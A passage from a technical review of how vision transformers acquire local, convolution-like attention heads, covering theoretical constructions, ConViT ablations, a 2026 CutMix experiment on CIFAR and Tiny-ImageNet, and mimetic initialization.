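$$-\alpha\lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2 = -\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(\Delta_1\delta_1 + \Delta_2\delta_2) - \alpha\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

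The last part is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The remainder is a dot product of two vectors with three entries each:

$$v = \alpha\,(-1,\; 2\Delta_1,\; 2\Delta_2), \qquad r_\delta = (\lVert\delta\rVert^2,\; \delta_1,\; \delta_2)$$

For a head that should copy the patch immediately to the right, Δ is zero rows down and one column across. That patch scores α. The query's own position, the patch two columns to the right and the two diagonal neighbours on the right all score 0, and the left-hand neighbour scores −3α. The target's score is therefore α higher than the next-highest scores, and each of those four patches receives $e^{-\alpha}$ times the target's weight. Away from the image border, the target gets 32 percent of the attention when α is 1, 62 percent when it is 2, and 97 percent when it is 5 (calculated for this report).

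Only an infinite α would give the target all the weight, but because computers round numbers, a finite α can be enough. Cordonnier and colleagues suggest 46 for 32-bit arithmetic. The positions nearest the target then get about $10^{-20}$ times its weight, which is too little to make a practical difference.

Nine such heads, one for each offset in the 3 by 3 block, make up the convolution. Each head copies the vector at its own offset and multiplies it by its own matrix $W^{(h)}$, the product of its value matrix and its share of the output matrix. Because the layer adds up the results, the output at position *q* is

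$$\sum_{h=1}^{9} x_{q+\Delta_h}\, W^{(h)}$$

which is the definition of a convolution with $W^{(h)}$ as the kernel weights. To detect a vertical edge, for example, one can give the three heads on the left a weight of −1, the three on the right +1, and the middle three 0. The output is then the difference in brightness between the two sides.

Cordonnier and colleagues also prove a more general version that doesn't require perfectly sharp heads. It's enough that some weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns isolates each of the nine positions. Head width is a stricter condition, because the width of one head limits the number of output channels a layer can reproduce. A Base model's 64-dimensional heads could reproduce a convolution with 64 output channels, far fewer than the 768 entries of its patch vectors.

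The proof treats every pixel as a separate input, but a ViT works on patches, and a convolution can straddle the boundary between two of them. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the construction to patches. Nine heads are enough for any kernel less than twice as wide as a patch (up to 31 by 31 pixels for 16-pixel patches), and the paper proves that eight are too few. But the construction needs heads at least as wide as the full patch vector, which standard ViTs don't have. It also needs a positional term separate from content, so it doesn't apply to a model that has only added position embeddings. Such a model can still approximate the construction, as the left, right, above and below heads in *AttentionViz* show.

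Li and colleagues conclude that ViTs do poorly on small datasets because they generalise badly from few examples, not because they cannot represent a convolution. More recently, *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) describes both convolution and attention as ways of selecting neighbours and adding up their values. In *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), ordinary self-attention is the case in which every patch counts as a neighbour. Only the learned weights can make a head local in that case.

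### Heads that find the grid themselves

An attention layer can represent a convolution, but training may not produce one. Cordonnier and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network of six attention layers and nine heads per layer. In the version whose attention depended only on position, each head learned its centre Δ and width, and the centres started at random offsets. After training, the heads in the lower layers formed a grid around the query pixel, while those in deeper layers attended farther away. This network reached 93.8 percent accuracy, the same as a ResNet-18.

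Local heads also appeared when the network had to learn the vectors $r_\delta$ from a random start. Some heads in the first two layers attended to single pixels at a fixed offset, and accuracy was 91.8 percent. When the attention score also depended on content, fewer heads did this, most of them in the second and third layers, and accuracy dropped to 87.1 percent. The researchers suspect that the extra parameters made this version harder to train.

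So CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can be enough for offset heads to form in a network that receives relative positions. This result and the MAE models' offset heads both suggest that a shortage of images was not the only reason the large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not attend locally.

A side experiment suggests that a network doesn't need the full grid. In a variant whose heads' attention could also stretch into ellipses, Cordonnier and colleagues removed the 15 of 54 heads that attended to very thin stripes or almost uniformly. This left five of the six layers with fewer than nine heads, too few for a 3 by 3 convolution. After further training, accuracy returned to its original 93.4 percent.

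### Why gradient descent might favour locality

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, ask why training produces such patterns when nothing in the loss rewards them. They answer with a theorem about an artificial dataset and a much simplified ViT.

In the dataset, the patches of every image fall into the same groups, such as 2 by 2 blocks. Each image has a label of +1 or −1. In one randomly chosen group, every patch contains a certain feature with the sign of the label. Patches in the other groups occasionally contain the feature too, but with a random sign. All patches also contain noise.

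Adding up all the patches doesn't work because there are many more distracting patches than signal patches. Suppose an image with label +1 has 16 patches in four blocks, where the signal block sums to +4 and the other three sum to −2, −2 and −1. The total is −1, which has the wrong sign. Cubing each block's sum before adding gives 64 − 8 − 8 − 1 = 47, so the predicted label is correct. This requires knowing which patches belong together.

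The simplified model has one layer and one head. Its attention scores depend only on position, and gradient descent adjusts the score of each pair of positions directly. A single vector *v* reads the feature from the patches, and a polynomial with a cube or a higher odd power plays the part of the cubing step. Jelassi and colleagues prove that training then goes through three stages:

1. The vector *v* turns toward the feature while the attention scores barely change. The model is still adding up all the patches, so it classifies badly.
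2. To lower the loss further, the attention has to change. Scores between patches of the same group grow much faster than scores between patches of different groups.
3. With the groups separated, *v* grows again and the error approaches zero.

At the end of training, the highest scores for each patch belong to exactly the patches in its own group, which Jelassi and colleagues call patch association. They also prove that a transformer can classify this dataset almost perfectly without any patch association, so the grouping is a result of gradient descent and not just of the task. On a new task with the same groups but a different feature, a model that keeps its learned attention needs a number of examples that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of patches, while an algorithm that doesn't know the groups needs a number that grows as a power of the number of patches.

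In this account, the model learns which patches belong together, whether or not they are close. To test this on real images, the researchers cut CIFAR-100 pictures into squares and rearranged them the same way in every picture. Convolutional networks did much worse when the squares were small, but the ViT's accuracy stayed the same. Its position embeddings looked disordered, but reversing the rearrangement revealed the familiar local pattern. Local attention in a ViT may therefore be a special case that arises because adjacent patches in photographs usually belong together.

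The theorem covers a much simpler model than L/16, which has many layers and heads, uses content as well as position in its attention scores, and has to learn thousands of features. The paper's own test of this gap is encouraging, though. A Tiny ViT whose attention used only positions reached 68.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 71.9 for an ordinary one, so a model can get most of its accuracy with attention patterns that never change with the image, at least at that size.

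The theorem guarantees patch association when the number of training examples is some polynomial in the size of the problem, so we can't use it to determine whether 1.3 million images are enough. Jelassi and colleagues also trained a one-layer ViT on patches of independent random noise, labelled by a small convolutional network. It reached a low test error without learning patch association, and its position embeddings showed no trace of the convolution. Good accuracy therefore doesn't always require the matching spatial pattern, so a model that lacks local heads may still perform well.

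### The gate

ConViT replaces the attention in the first 10 of 12 layers with what d'Ascoli and colleagues call gated positional self-attention. Each head has two attention patterns, one from content and one from position, and mixes them:

$$A_{ij} = \bigl(1 - \sigma(\lambda)\bigr)\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right) + \sigma(\lambda)\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\bigl(v \cdot r_{ij}\bigr)$$

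Here λ is the head's trainable gating parameter, and $\sigma(\lambda) = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. The offset vectors $r_{ij}$ are the three-entry vectors from the convolution construction and stay fixed during training. The head learns *v*, which sets the centre and spread of its positional attention.

A simpler design would add the content and positional scores inside one softmax. d'Ascoli and colleagues tried this and found that the positional scores were so large that the content had little effect. The model was ahead of DeiT early in training, but it remained convolutional and DeiT eventually overtook it. ConViT instead applies a separate softmax to each set of scores, so the gate alone sets the balance between content and position.

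Every λ starts at 1, which gives position 73 percent of the weight and content 27 percent. A higher starting value would have made the heads more positional, but the sigmoid is nearly flat at higher values, so the gate could have become stuck. The models have 4, 9 or 16 heads per layer, to match kernels of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. The code in Hugging Face's *ConViT Model* starts with α equal to 1 and with value matrices that pass each patch through unchanged. For nine heads, the attention centres are the nine offsets of the 3 by 3 block. For four heads, the centres lie half a patch from the query both horizontally and vertically, so no patch sits on a centre, and each head spreads most of its positional attention evenly over four patches.

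These are fairly soft convolutions. In the nine-head model, the central head's positional attention has a mean distance of about 0.8 patch widths. But if its content attention starts out close to uniform, the mixture of the two has a mean distance of about 2.5 patch widths, or 41 pixels (the writer's arithmetic).

### Which layers left locality

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained ConViT on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe and tracked each layer's mean attention distance, averaged over its heads. The distance grew in all ten gated layers. It ended up lower than in DeiT, so part of the starting pattern survived. The first layer and the last gated layers moved furthest from locality, while the layers between them stayed more local, the second layer most of all.

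The gates show a similar pattern in the upper layers. In ConViT-S, the average positional share of attention fell in every layer and reached practically zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 kept a high share. A head with a high positional share isn't necessarily local, because it can also widen its reach. In the second layer of the smallest model, for example, one positional head stayed tightly local and another spread out.

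The first layer moved far from its local start, which fits poorly with the idea that the very lowest layers need to be local. After training, attention was most local in the second layer. The first layer probably still contains some local heads, since an average can hide a few and individual gates there remained high. But the result is another reason not to judge a model by its lowest layer alone.

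In the trained ConViT-Ti, switching off positional attention in three layers lowered accuracy from 73.1 to 63.5 percent, and switching off content attention lowered it to 62.3 percent, so the two mattered about equally in those layers. When all ten gated layers were changed, accuracy was 46.8 percent without positional attention and only 1.3 percent without content attention. These results may overstate how much either kind matters, because attention was switched off after training.

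### Accuracy with fewer images

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained ConViT-S on the same fractions of ImageNet-1k as DeiT-S, again keeping the total number of image presentations constant. The accuracies below are in percent, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Share of ImageNet-1k | Images, roughly | DeiT-S | ConViT-S | Gain in points | Share of DeiT's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
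| 5% | 65,000 | 34.8 | 47.8 | 13.0 | 20% |
| 10% | 130,000 | 48.0 | 59.6 | 11.6 | 22% |
| 30% | 390,000 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 7.6 | 22% |
| 50% | 650,000 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 100% | 1.3 million | 79.9 | 81.4 | 1.5 | 7% |

The gain shrinks steadily as the data grows. The study reports it relative to DeiT's accuracy, where it falls from 37 percent to 2 percent. This makes the decline look steeper because DeiT's accuracy is so low on the smallest subset. The share of DeiT's errors that ConViT removes stays about the same from 5 to 30 percent of the data, then falls.

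ConViT's advantage can also be measured by how many more images DeiT would need to match it. ConViT-S with 5 percent of the data does as well as DeiT-S with 10 percent. Interpolating between the other rows shows that DeiT-S would need about twice as many images to match ConViT-S at 10 percent of ImageNet, and about 1.6 times as many at 30 and 50 percent. That difference is valuable for anyone with a small dataset, but it is very small next to the 230-fold difference in size between ImageNet-1k and JFT-300M.

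The comparison slightly favours ConViT, because ConViT-S has 27 million parameters and nine heads per layer, while DeiT-S has 22 million and six. But extra size doesn't explain the pattern, because in a larger pair of models called S+, matched in size and number of heads, ConViT still gained 11.9 points on 10 percent of the data and 3.1 points on all of it.

ConViT also compares well with convolutional networks. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite an earlier search through several thousand convolutional models, the best of which reached 56.4 percent accuracy when trained on a tenth of ImageNet. ConViT-S scored about three points higher, though differences in training recipe could account for some of the gap.

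### Separating the local start from the new layers

Besides starting with local heads, ConViT differs from DeiT in having relative positions, a gate, and a class token that joins only after the gated layers. d'Ascoli and colleagues removed some of these parts from the S+ model, one or two at a time. In the versions without a working gate, position and content each get a fixed half of the attention. In the last two rows of the table, the attention in the first ten layers isn't trained.

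| Version | All of ImageNet-1k | 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| ConViT-S+ | 82.2 | 59.7 |
| Gate fixed | 82.0 | 57.4 |
| No convolutional start | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| Gate fixed and no convolutional start | 81.6 | 54.6 |
| DeiT-S+ | 79.1 | 47.8 |
| Convolutional start, attention frozen | 78.6 | 54.3 |
| Random start, attention frozen | 73.7 | 44.8 |

On 10 percent of the data, the convolutional start adds 2.8 points, with or without a working gate. On the full dataset, it adds 0.8 points with the gate and 0.4 without it. The 0.4-point gain may be within the variation between training runs, which the table doesn't give. Even so, the convolutional start clearly helps more when images are scarce.

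Most of ConViT's improvement over DeiT remains when the gate is fixed and the heads don't start out convolutional. This version beats DeiT by 6.8 points on a tenth of the data and by 2.5 points on all of it. Its new layers receive the offset and squared distance between patches directly, so a head can become local by changing three numbers, whereas DeiT has to learn from examples which of its 196 positions are neighbours. Making locality easy to learn therefore seems to help more than starting with it. This version also adds the class token late, as the full ConViT does, which may contribute to the improvement.

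We don't know whether the heads in that version became local, because d'Ascoli and colleagues published attention distances only for the full ConViT and DeiT, both trained on all of ImageNet-1k. If the heads did become local, the 6.8 points would be good evidence that local heads improve accuracy when data is scarce. If not, relative position must help in some other way.

The frozen models give the most direct evidence about locality because their attention can't change during training. Among them, the convolutional start beat a random start by 9.5 points on 10 percent of the data and by 4.9 points on the full set. The model with frozen local attention also beat a DeiT with trainable attention by 6.5 points on the small set, but fell half a point behind it on the full set. Such a network combines each patch with its neighbours in a fixed way, so most of the learning happens in the small networks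 that process each patch separately.

d'Ascoli and colleagues take this near-tie as a reason to doubt that attention is the key to the success of ViTs. They also ask whether a start from trained convolutions would save even more data than a start from random ones, an idea that *Transformed CNNs* (2021) takes up by recasting trained convolutional layers as self-attention.

The frozen models show that local attention works better than random attention when a network is limited to one fixed pattern. An ordinary ViT can compensate in other ways, so the 9.5 points are probably an upper estimate of what it would lose without local heads.

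### The gain by model size

All the models in the next table were trained on the full ImageNet-1k. In the "+" pairs, DeiT and ConViT have the same width and number of heads, while in the others ConViT has more heads.

| Model size | DeiT | ConViT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti | 72.2 | 73.1 | 0.9 |
| S | 79.8 | 81.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 81.8 | 82.4 | 0.6 |
| Ti+ | 75.9 | 76.7 | 0.8 |
| S+ | 79.0 | 82.2 | 3.2 |
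| B+ | 77.5 | 82.5 | 5.0 |

d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional start is especially useful for large models on small datasets, since a larger model leaves more for the data to determine. The "+" pairs fit this conclusion, but the other pairs don't, as the gain is smallest for the Base model. The growing gain in the "+" pairs comes mostly from DeiT getting worse. DeiT-S+ scores below the smaller DeiT-S, and DeiT-B+ scores below both. The team suggest themselves that ConViT may simply tolerate the smaller batches and lower learning rate of these models better.

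The ConViT paper also points out that larger models attend by position in more layers. Some heads keep doing so up to layer 4 in ConViT-Ti, layer 5 in ConViT-S and layer 6 in ConViT-B. This could mean that larger models benefit more from a convolutional start. But the three models have 4, 9 and 16 heads per layer, and having more heads makes it more likely that at least one in a given layer keeps attending by position.

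Comparing DeiT-B+ with ConViT-B+ is still the closest the study comes to testing the ImageNet-only L/16 with local heads. DeiT-B+ is as wide as L/16 and, like it, does worse than a smaller model trained on the same images. ConViT-B+ is the most accurate model in the table. Built-in help with locality can therefore accompany a large recovery in accuracy without additional images.

It is unclear whether starting from local heads produced this recovery. At the S+ size, 2.5 of the 3.1 points gained on the full dataset came without it, and there is no such breakdown for B+. It is also unknown whether DeiT-B+ lacked local heads. If its lower layers contained them, its poor accuracy would have to come from something else, such as unstable training, and ConViT's advantage at that size would provide little evidence about L/16.

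## Small datasets from scratch: the 2026 CutMix experiment

ConViT made locality easier to learn by changing the attention layers. In May 2026, Santiago Toledo and Martínez kept a plain ViT and changed only its training recipe, to test whether augmentation could produce local heads with only a few tens of thousands of training images. On CIFAR-100, the shortest mean attention distance of any head fell from 0.316 to 0.008, on a scale where opposite corner patches are 1 apart. They attribute the fall to CutMix, which DeiT's recipe also included.

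### One small model, two recipes

The model has 2.4 million parameters, 8 layers with 8 heads each, and learned position embeddings. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. They chose the patch size to give an 8 by 8 grid on every dataset, so the distances are comparable. They held out a fifth of each training set for validation, leaving 40,000 training images for each CIFAR dataset and 80,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

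The plain recipe uses only random crops and horizontal flips. The modern recipe adds CutMix, AutoAugment and label smoothing. On Tiny-ImageNet, random changes of colour and lighting replace AutoAugment. On each dataset, the two recipes use the same optimiser, learning rate schedule and weight decay, and neither uses dropout.

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, define the mixture of two images $x_A$ and $x_B$ with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$ as

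$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B$$

The mask *M* is 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The share λ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image. If λ is 0.6, a square from a cat picture, about 20 pixels or five patches wide, replaces part of a CIFAR picture of a dog, and the label becomes 60 percent dog and 40 percent cat. The modern recipe applies CutMix to each batch with 60 percent probability.

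AutoAugment alters one image at a time. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) used a search algorithm to look for the combination of operations that gave the highest validation accuracy. The result is a list of sub-policies. Each sub-policy has two operations, such as a rotation and a shear, and each operation has its own probability and strength. During training, a randomly chosen sub-policy is applied to each image. According to *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), the final list has 25 sub-policies and the search required training thousands of models. Santiago Toledo and Martínez used the list found for CIFAR-10 on both CIFAR sets.

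Label smoothing changes the target but not the image. In the notation of *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020), a label **y** over *K* classes becomes $(1-\theta)\mathbf{y} + \theta/K$. With the θ of 0.05 used here, the true class in CIFAR-100 has a target of 0.9505 and each of the other 99 classes has 0.0005. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that label smoothing brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

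### Distances on the three datasets

The table gives test accuracy in percent and the lowest mean attention distance among all 64 heads, averaged over 5,000 test images. The distances in patch widths were calculated for this report.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, modern | Lowest distance, plain | Lowest distance, modern | In patch widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.46 | 84.84 | 0.317 | 0.199 | 3.1 → 2.0 |
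| CIFAR-100 | 48.53 | 63.38 | 0.316 | 0.008 | 3.1 → 0.08 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 34.89 | 41.92 | 0.301 | 0.244 | 3.0 → 2.4 |

Under the plain recipe, even the most local head attended about three patches away on average, compared with 4.1 for uniform attention. Zhu and colleagues suspected that their ViT, trained on CIFAR with the same two augmentations, had failed to learn local relations, but they had only attention maps averaged over heads. These distances support their suspicion, though they come from a different and smaller model.

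The heads in the plain runs stayed global without the strong weight decay and dropout that might explain why the large models lacked local heads after training on ImageNet. These runs used no dropout, and their weight decay was so weak that it would shrink the weights by less than 3 percent over the longest run allowed (again the writer's arithmetic). The number of parameters per image doesn't explain the small ViT's global heads either. It has about 60 parameters per CIFAR training image, slightly fewer than a Base model has per ImageNet-1k image, and B/32 did form local heads on ImageNet-1k.

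The modern recipe reduced the lowest mean attention distance on all three datasets, but only training on CIFAR-100 produced a head with a very short reach. The most local CIFAR-10 head has a mean distance of about 1.9 patches, which is what a patch away from the border would have if it attended equally to the 5 by 5 block around it. On an 8 by 8 grid, that block covers 39 percent of the image.

The contrast between the CIFAR sets is odd, because they have the same number of images at the same resolution and the training recipe was identical. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, and local detail may be more useful for telling finer classes apart. But Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, and its heads changed least. Training on Tiny-ImageNet also used a lower learning rate and no AutoAugment, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

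### A head that attends to its own patch

Adjacent patches are 0.101 apart on this scale, so a head that put all its attention on one adjacent patch would score 0.101. A head that averaged over the 3 by 3 block around the query would score about 0.108. The CIFAR-100 minimum is far lower, at 0.008, or about 0.08 patch widths. Since every other patch is at least one patch width away, at least 92 percent of that head's attention to patches is on the query's own patch.

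This head is what Walmer and colleagues call a strict local head. It takes in almost nothing from neighbouring patches, so it can't do what an early convolution does. Santiago Toledo and Martínez write that it concentrates on "a few immediately adjacent patches", but its score rules that out.

A patch's attention to itself may be something of a default. Lee, Lee and Song (2021), in *Vision Transformer for Small-Size Datasets*, point out that a token's query and key come from the same vector, so their dot product tends to be large. In a ViT of 2.8 million parameters, trained with CutMix and other strong augmentation, they blocked every patch from attending to itself. The model therefore could not have any strict local heads, yet accuracy rose from 73.8 to 74.3 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 57.1 to 58.3 percent on Tiny-ImageNet.

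The head at 0.008 is one of eight in its layer. In the CIFAR-100 heatmap, the whole first layer has short distances under the modern recipe, and distances generally lengthen toward the last layer. Some of the other first-layer heads may well average over real neighbourhoods, but the heatmap shows their distances only as colours. The numerical comparison between recipes uses the minimum, which a single unusual head can determine.

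### Eight combinations on CIFAR-100

To find out which ingredient was responsible, Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained the model with all eight combinations of the three.

| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Accuracy | Lowest distance | In patch widths | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 48.53 | 0.316 | 3.13 | 0.551 |
| no | no | yes | 49.19 | 0.315 | 3.12 | 0.635 |
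| no | yes | no | 55.22 | 0.254 | 2.51 | 0.763 |
| no | yes | yes | 55.60 | 0.210 | 2.08 | 0.644 |
| yes | no | no | 55.12 | 0.021 | 0.21 | 0.096 |
| yes | no | yes | 55.11 | 0.024 | 0.24 | 0.106 |
| yes | yes | no | 60.34 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| yes | yes | yes | 63.38 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.047 |

The minimum is 0.024 or less in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. Santiago Toledo and Martínez conclude that CutMix is the only component that induces locality, and that AutoAugment and label smoothing have no independent effect.

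The first half of that conclusion is well supported for this model on CIFAR-100, if "locality" means a strict local head, but the second half isn't. AutoAugment alone lowered the minimum by 0.062, to a value they call "nearly identical to the Baseline", and by 0.106 when combined with label smoothing. On Tiny-ImageNet, they count a fall of 0.057 as evidence that the modern recipe induces locality. If that fall is an effect, the two larger falls with AutoAugment are too.

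The same inconsistency appears in the absolute values. Without CutMix, the CIFAR-100 minimum is 0.210, and they say the locality pattern has disappeared. With CutMix, the CIFAR-10 minimum is 0.199, only a tenth of a patch shorter, and the Tiny-ImageNet minimum is 0.244, which is longer. So adding CutMix did not produce a strict local head on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet.

The experiment ran every combination of the three ingredients, so each can be judged from four pairs of runs that differ only in that ingredient. CutMix clearly has the largest effect, lowering the minimum by 0.258 on average, compared with 0.049 for AutoAugment and 0.011 for label smoothing (the writer's arithmetic). AutoAugment probably has an effect too, because it lowers the minimum in all four pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if it had none.

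The entropies suggest what that might be. Suppose the most local head gives a fixed share of its attention to its own patch and spreads the rest evenly across the image. The distance then determines the share, which gives a predicted entropy. The table compares these predictions, which are also the writer's own, with the lowest entropy in each run that used CutMix or AutoAugment.

| Added to the plain recipe | Share on own patch | Predicted entropy | Lowest entropy measured |
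|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 40% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AutoAugment, label smoothing | 51% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| CutMix | 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CutMix, label smoothing | 94% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| CutMix, AutoAugment | 98% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All three | 98% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The match is surprisingly close. It suggests that AutoAugment also produces a head that favours its own patch, and that CutMix takes this much further. The two groups would then differ only in degree, even though the distances separate them sharply. This interpretation rests on only two numbers per run, the lowest distance and the lowest entropy. They may come from different heads, and other attention patterns could give the same pair. For the remaining two runs, plain training and label smoothing alone, the prediction is about 0.88, but the measured values are much lower. In those runs the two minima probably come from different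 heads, or the heads have another pattern.

All of these runs used one random seed, and Santiago Toledo and Martínez did not measure how much the distances vary between seeds. The variation could be large. Label smoothing alone changed the lowest distance by only 0.001, but the highest distance in the model fell from 0.588 to 0.463. Either label smoothing has a sizeable effect on the most distant heads, or an extreme value can shift by 0.1 from one run to the next. If the second is true, the changes of 0.057 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.106 on CIFAR-100 may both be noise.

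The CutMix effect on CIFAR-100 is larger than that and appears in all four pairs, which partly compensates for the single seed. But the runs share starting weights, so a quirk of those weights could recur in all of them. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the ablation doesn't cover the other two datasets.

### Training time as a possible cause

CutMix may also have changed how long the model trained. Training on CIFAR lasted up to 600 passes over the data, but stopped early if validation accuracy hadn't improved for 20 passes. Augmentation delays overfitting, and Yun and colleagues found that CutMix needs more passes before training converges. The plain runs may therefore have stopped much earlier, but Santiago Toledo and Martínez don't report how long any run lasted.

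Stopping early would also leave the learning rate high, because the schedule lowers it gradually over the full 600 passes. A run that ended after 60 would still be at about 98 percent of the peak rate. The plain model might then have had fewer updates and no chance to settle at a low learning rate.

Training time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AutoAugment should also delay overfitting, and it raised accuracy as much as CutMix did without producing a strict local head. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that attention in DeiT-S became local within the first few passes over ImageNet, although their training recipe included CutMix from the start. Training all eight versions for the same number of passes and measuring the heads along the way would show how much the early stopping matters.

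### Equal accuracy with different heads

The model reached 55.12 percent accuracy with CutMix alone and 55.22 percent with AutoAugment alone. The difference is ten of the 10,000 test images, well within sampling error. Yet the most local head had an attention distance of 0.2 patches with CutMix and 2.5 with AutoAugment. Adding label smoothing to both gave similar results, with 55.11 percent accuracy and a minimum distance of 0.2 patches for CutMix, and 55.60 percent and 2.1 patches for AutoAugment.

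A small ViT can gain more than six points of accuracy over plain training without a strict local head. It can also improve substantially once it has one. Adding AutoAugment to CutMix moved the minimum by only 0.012 but raised accuracy by 5.2 points. These results are a serious problem for any simple account that attributes poor accuracy on small datasets to missing local heads.

The results don't support Santiago Toledo and Martínez's further claim that accuracy and locality are independent. The four runs with CutMix average 58.5 percent accuracy and the four without it 52.1, and the two best models both have a strict local head. CutMix could still improve accuracy partly by changing attention, while AutoAugment improves it in another way. AutoAugment alone also changed attention, raising the lowest entropy from 0.551 to 0.763 and narrowing the range of distances from 0.316–0.588 to 0.254–0.436,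 although the paper says it leaves the geometry of attention unaltered.

CutMix also helps convolutional networks, whose early layers are local however they are trained. When Yun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, CutMix lowered its error from 16.5 to 14.5 percent. CutMix must therefore improve accuracy partly in ways unrelated to making attention local. The ViT gained more, at 6.6 percentage points, but it also started with a much higher error rate.

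In an earlier experiment on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose as attention became more local. Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Locality Guidance for Improving Vision Transformers on Tiny Datasets*, trained transformers to imitate the internal features of a small convolutional network while also learning the class labels. For DeiT-Ti, the attention distance averaged over all heads and layers fell by 45 percent, and accuracy rose from 65.1 to 78.2 percent. For ConViT-Ti, which starts with built-in locality, the distance fell by 32 percent and accuracy rose by only 3.6 points. These results fit the view that a plain ViT on a small dataset suffers from a lack of locality, but the transformers also learned useful features from the convolutional network, so DeiT-Ti's 13-point gain can't all be attributed to locality.

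The 2026 models are also far less accurate than small ViTs can be on these datasets. The unmodified ViT of Lee and colleagues, only slightly larger, reached 93.6 percent on CIFAR-10, 73.8 on CIFAR-100 and 57.1 on Tiny-ImageNet after 100 passes, about 9, 10 and 15 points more than the modern recipe. Lee and colleagues used more augmentation and much stronger weight decay, and did not publish attention distances. A component that strongly affects accuracy and the heads in an undertrained model may affect them less in a well-trained one.

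### Why CutMix might shorten attention

Santiago Toledo and Martínez propose that CutMix forces the model to classify from parts of an image. Global information may be missing or come from another image, so the early layers learn to extract what they can from small neighbourhoods. Yun and colleagues designed CutMix with partial views in mind and found that it helped convolutional networks locate objects.

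If this explanation were right, heads should gather information from neighbouring patches, but the clearest result is a head that gathers almost none. A slightly different explanation fits better. In a mixed picture, a distant patch often comes from the other image, an adjacent patch less often, and the query's own patch belongs to one image unless the rectangle's edge cuts through it. A query is therefore least likely to mix the two images if it attends to its own patch. This is also speculation, and it doesn't explain why the same training had so much less effect on CIFAR-10.

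Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, show that both CutMix and Mixup act as penalties on the gradients of the model's output with respect to the input pixels. The penalty depends on the distance between pixels for CutMix, but not for Mixup, which blends two whole images. This dependence could plausibly favour some spatial patterns of attention over others, although Park, Yun and Chun do not derive local heads from it.

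Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest future runs with Cutout and Mixup, which would help separate these accounts. Cutout blanks out a square, so it gives the model partial views with no second image. Mixup adds a second image but leaves no region missing. If Cutout produces strict local heads and Mixup doesn't, partial views are the likelier cause. If neither does, the heads may form only when part of the frame comes from another image, as happens only with CutMix.

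## Supplying the attention pattern instead of the data

If a ViT does badly on small datasets because it lacks local heads, giving it those heads should raise its accuracy. Researchers have tried this by starting the network with nearly local attention, by changing the attention formula, and by having the network imitate a convolutional network or a pretrained ViT. Most of these methods do raise accuracy. But they can also make a network easier to train or add local processing outside the attention heads, so a gain alone doesn't show that the lack of local heads caused the low accuracy.

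### Copying the pattern in pretrained weights

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, examined the weights of a Tiny ViT pretrained on ImageNet. In many heads, the product of the query and key matrices had large positive values along its diagonal, so it roughly resembled the identity matrix. The product of the value and output matrices had a negative diagonal. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 showed these patterns much less clearly. Trockman and Kolter therefore started new models with both:

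$$W_Q W_K^\top \approx 0.7\,Z_1 + 0.7\,I, \qquad W_V W_{\mathrm{proj}} \approx 0.4\,Z_2 - 0.4\,I$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ contain small random numbers. A standard matrix factorisation then gives separate matrices whose products approximate these targets. The method needs no images and almost no computation.

When the query–key product is close to the identity, the score of two patches is roughly the dot product of their own vectors. Each patch then attends most to itself and to patches with similar content and position. The method also uses sinusoidal position embeddings, fixed patterns of sine and cosine waves that are similar for neighbouring patches from the start. Trockman and Kolter estimate the initial attention as

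$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{0.7\,d\,I + 0.7\,PP^\top}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

where *d* is the width of the model, *k* the width of one head and *P* the matrix of position embeddings. The term with *I* favours the query's own patch, and $PP^\top$ favours its neighbours. In a Tiny model with *d* = 192 and *k* = 64, the first term adds 16.8 to the score of the query's own patch (the writer's arithmetic), which would leave almost nothing for the others. Real attention is softer, because neighbouring patches look alike and narrow heads can only approximate the identity. Even so, the formula pushes heads toward attending to their own patch more than toward convolution.

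The gains in accuracy, in percentage points, were large in most settings:

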